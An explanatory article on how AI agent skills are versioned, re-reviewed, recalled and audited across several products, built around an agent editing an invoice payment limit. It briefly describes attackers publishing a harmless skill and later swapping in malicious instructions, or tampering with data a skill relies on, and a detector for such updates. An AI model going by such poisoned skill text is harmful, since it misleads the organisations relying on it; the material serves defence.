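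Skills change often, at least those that people keep developing. *Agent Skill Evolution* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) traced the history of 3,159 public skills with at least two versions. The median time between successive versions was less than three days, and an AI agent or bot had signed 37.6% of the revisions. Of the skills whose text changed, 55% gained or lost a rule or a step.

These edits also change what agents do. Wang and colleagues gave four agents 80 tasks that each called for a newly added rule. The agents took the required action in 42 to 62% of runs with the old version of the skill and in 58 to 81% with the new version. About half of this gain remained when the agents had to decide for themselves whether to open the skill. The rules in the test named a command, file or identifier, so the effect of changing a payment limit could be larger or smaller.

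### A one-digit edit

Suppose the manager approved a version for the Dublin accountants, who all have a limit of €5,000, and the skill now states both the figure and the currency. Later the accountant's own limit rises to €7,000, and the agent changes the 5 to a 7. The skill now gives everyone else in the office the wrong limit.

What happens next depends on the product. The table includes two products not mentioned earlier. pnpm, which installs JavaScript packages, can also install skills that come with them. Skillcrew is an open-source tool that copies a team's skills from one shared repository to every member's machine.

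| Rule | Who decides on the edit | When colleagues' agents use €7,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's company library, "Requires review" | A reviewer | After approval |
| Skill shared directly in Claude | Nobody but the author | At the next use |
| pnpm | Nobody, once someone has approved the package | When the project installs the new version |
| OpenClaw's former proposal flow | The user, for that exact revision | After approval, if they use the same agent |
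| Metere's scheme | A person, and then whoever verifies skills | In a later session |
| Zep, with a library for each agent | A person, and then the receiving library's gates | When that library admits the new copy |
| Skillcrew | Whoever reviews changes to the repository | Within about an hour of the merge |

In Claude's company library, everyone stays on the approved version until a reviewer approves the next one, and then they move to it automatically. The manager would see the changed digit and know that the other accountants still have the old limit, but an IT administrator would probably approve the change. If the accountant had also shared the skill directly with a colleague, that colleague's agent would already be using the €7,000 limit, so two people in the same office could be working to different limits.

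pnpm's *Agent Skills* gives the broadest approval. It covers every skill in a package "in every later version", which presumably includes skills that the package's author hasn't written yet.

OpenClaw's former flow tied each approval to the exact revision the user had read, to guard against edits made between reading and approving. According to OpenClaw's *Proposal content, support files, and the agent tool*, a decision could carry a hash, a short code computed from the text that changes if even one character does. If the accountant read a proposal for €7,000 and the agent then revised it to €70,000, the hashes would differ and OpenClaw would reject the approval. A proposal also went stale if the live skill changed before the user applied it, because the user had compared the proposal with text that was no longer in use.

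Metere is stricter and forbids an agent from editing a skill during a session. An attempted edit counts as an irreversible action, so a person must decide whether to allow it, and the log records the attempt even if the person refuses. An approved edit produces a new skill, which somebody must verify before the next session, even if only one digit changed. But repeating Metere's test wouldn't show whether €7,000 was the right limit, because the test doesn't check amounts.

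Zep also requires a new decision when someone copies a skill to another agent's library. The skill becomes a candidate there, however well established it was in the first library. If the second library approves candidates automatically, the skill could still go live without anyone there reading it.

In Skillcrew, the next sync would replace the accountant's edit with the team's version, even on the accountant's own machine. Skillcrew keeps the edited version as a backup, which the accountant can propose to the team. This keeps the office consistent, but the accountant's agent goes back to the old limit until someone accepts the change.

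### Reviewing every update or trusting the author

These rules differ mainly in whether an approval covers a text or the person who maintains it. Supporters of re-review argue that an attacker can publish a harmless skill, wait for approval and then change it. In *Agent Skill Security*, Badhe and Tiwari (2026) tested a system that treats every update as a new submission. The system checks who published the update, which packages it imports and how much the new instructions differ in meaning from the old ones. It caught 92.5% of malicious updates.

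The system also flagged 37% of harmless updates, mostly because authors had reorganized their text. If one update in a thousand were malicious, only about one flagged update in 400 would be malicious. The measure of difference is also poorly suited to the invoice skill. Changing a 5 to a 7 barely alters the meaning of the file as a whole, so the system would probably accept that change but hold back a harmless rewrite of the introduction.

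A person could review the updates instead, and this may take less time than the three-day interval suggests, because revisions come in bursts. Among the skills Wang and colleagues studied, the first and last versions were a median of only two revisions apart. A library of 200 such skills would produce roughly 400 updates over the whole period they observed, which would take about 33 hours to review at five minutes each. Agents that constantly patch their skills would produce far more (the Hermes agent made twenty changes in eight days), but an author can let those changes accumulate in a private copy and submit the result.

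The case for trusting the author is that a dangerous version of a skill can stay in use while its correction awaits approval. Suppose the company discovers a fraud and lowers the Dublin limit from €5,000 to €3,000. Under "Requires review", every colleague's agent keeps marking invoices up to €5,000 as ready until somebody approves the correction, whereas a directly shared skill has the new limit at its next use. Owners in Claude's library can avoid this delay because their own submissions skip review, but then nobody checks their figures.

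pnpm gives no reason for its rule, but one is easy to suggest. A package's skills usually explain how to use that package. A project that installs version 5 of the code and keeps the instructions for version 4 will get errors, and it already lets the package's author change code that runs on its machines.

That argument is weaker for a company's own procedures. The Dublin accountants have no code from the accountant that the skill must match. An agent also wrote part of the skill. Trusting the accountant's updates means relying on the accountant to question a figure that is right for their own work.

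A company could re-review only the edits likely to change how an agent behaves. Wang and colleagues found that revisions to prose and examples alone hardly changed how well four small models followed a skill's existing rules. But sorting edits automatically is difficult. Their software missed about four fifths of the lines that stated a prohibition or a condition. A cruder filter would suit the invoice skill better. The company would send any edit that changes a number, a tool or the description to a reviewer, and publish the rest without review.

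### When the file stays the same

Re-reviewing edits doesn't catch a skill that becomes wrong without being edited. *Repo2Skill-Evo* (2026), a benchmark of skills that describe software projects, examined 105 selected releases from 57 projects. Each release made part of the project's skills obsolete, with a median of 92 outdated lines. Agents would still have loaded those lines, since nothing marked them as out of date.

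Agents were also unreliable at repairs, even with a full list of the changes in the release. They scored between 29.9% and 69.7% on a measure that rewards changing outdated lines and penalizes changing others. Some agents left obsolete text in place, and others rewrote instructions that were still correct. A company therefore shouldn't assume that an agent's automatic update has restored what the reviewer approved.

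Another option is to reopen an approval when something the skill depends on changes. In *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation*, Fan, Tian and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that first picks out the facts a skill needs to work, such as a version number in an installation command but not one in a comment. The monitor raised no false alarms in 599 cases where nothing important had changed, while a simpler check of every address and version had a false alarm rate of 40%. With the best model, the monitor found 76% of known problems. It also made repairs easier. A model fixed 78% of skills in one attempt when told which fact had changed, compared with 10% when told only that the skill was outdated.

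*Internal APIs Are All You Need* (2026) describes a marketplace of skills for using websites. Software tests the skills every six hours, and a skill with confirmed failures disappears from search until it passes again.

Neither system would detect a new approval limit, because the limit is in the company's finance policy and the agent can keep matching invoices without triggering an error. Someone would have to record that the skill depends on that policy and reopen the skill's approval when the policy changes. A simpler fallback is to have the skill's approval expire after a set period, such as a year, so that accounts payable has to check it again.

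The manager's earlier solution, in which the agent uses the limit of whoever is running the skill, avoids most of this. If the agent looks the limit up in the finance system, nobody has to edit the skill when the limit changes. But the approval then depends on who can change that record. Jiang and colleagues warn that an attacker can alter a skill's surroundings instead of the skill, and a limit kept in a spreadsheet that anyone can edit would be an easy target.

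The rules in the earlier table also don't depend on which model reads the skill, so an approval carries over to a new model. This is often reasonable. In *SkillCommit* (2026), skills written by two other models raised a small model's average accuracy on four tasks by 26 and 21 percentage points over having no skill. Wang and colleagues found that older and newer models responded about equally to added rules. If every approval expired when the model changed, reviewers would repeat a lot of work for little benefit.

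Some skills become unnecessary, and a company may want to shorten or retire them. *Beyond Gain* (2026) recommends making that decision separately for each model, based on how well the model does without the skill. When a skill adds nothing, the model may have already mastered the task, or it may fail with or without the skill.

Good performance without the skill isn't enough evidence that a payment limit can be removed. *Safe Skill Retirement for Physical Agents* (2026) points out that developers often upgrade a model and then delete any instructions whose removal doesn't lower test scores. Tests that contain only permitted tasks can't show what happens when someone lacks permission. If every test invoice is under €5,000, the agent will pass with or without the limit, and a developer could delete the most important line in the skill. Before removing the limit, the company needs to rerun a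 test in which the agent must refuse.

### Taking a skill back

If an approved skill turns out to be faulty, a company can restrict it in several ways before deleting it.

| Action | What happens for users | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend, in Gemini Enterprise | They still see the skill, labeled "Suspended", but can't use it | The owner can fix and test it, and an administrator can enable it again |
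| Disable, in Gemini Enterprise | The skill disappears from their gallery | The same, or an administrator can reject it |
| Reject, in Gemini Enterprise | Only the owner has the skill | The owner can use it privately |
| Deprecate, in Skillcrew | Those who have it keep it and see its replacement | New machines don't get it |
| Block, in Skillcrew | The next sync removes it | An administrator can change its status |
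| Remove from the library, in Claude | They lose it immediately | Nothing, because Claude deletes every version |

In Google Cloud, an administrator can reject a skill only if it is already disabled. The administrator has to enter a reason to suspend or reject a skill, but the instructions for disabling one don't include this step. Suspension seems the best first step for the invoice skill, because people can see from the label that the skill is unavailable on purpose.

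Skillcrew's blocked status works as a kill switch that individual teams can't override, but an offline machine keeps its last copy until it reconnects. If a company stops trusting the person who signed a skill, Metere holds that the software should also remove that skill from sessions already in progress, but leaves open the best way to do so. Metere's software rejects an old version once it has encountered a newer one, so nobody can quietly bring back a withdrawn text.

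A fast recall can make the invoice problem worse, because an agent without the skill has no limit and may mark an invoice for €30,000 as ready. The company should clearly remove a malicious skill immediately, but if a useful skill has one wrong figure, it should publish the corrected version before recalling the old one, or tell people to stop the work until the correction is ready.

### Skills approved under an older rule

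If a company using Claude tightens its publishing policy after discovering a bad skill, the change affects only later submissions. When owners switch Publishing from "Open" to "Requires review", unreviewed skills stay in the library alongside approved ones. Anthropic advises owners to check heavily used existing skills against the new rule and remove any that fail.

Turning Publishing off hides skills that members shared with the whole organization under an older setting from everyone except their authors. If the owners later choose "Requires review", those skills become visible to everyone again without a review, although an owner could reasonably expect a setting with that name to require one. Skills that members have shared with particular colleagues or groups stay available throughout.

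### People and work already affected

Most of these products do more to stop a skill than to tell users why it is gone. A disabled Gemini skill disappears from the gallery without explanation. Skillcrew's sync prints a message that the organization has blocked a skill, but people may not see it because the sync usually runs automatically. Anthropic does not describe any notice to people who lose a skill when it is removed. The organization has to write to them, and its message should ask them to stop using the skill and to check their past work.

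A recall, like an undo, doesn't send back to the manager any invoices that have already skipped that check. Zep has the most useful record for finding them, because an agent's software can record which version of a skill the agent used for each task. The company could then list every reconciliation done with the €7,000 version. Chalef and colleagues also handle the reverse case, in which the evidence behind a skill turns out to be bad. If someone deletes the record of a task, every skill that cites it becomes unavailable at once, and Zep schedules a repair.

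In Claude, the audit log records who shared a skill and with whom, but not the skill's contents. If an owner removes a faulty skill from the library, this also deletes its version history, which is the easiest way to establish when the 5 became a 7. The owner should save a copy of every version, with its dates, first.
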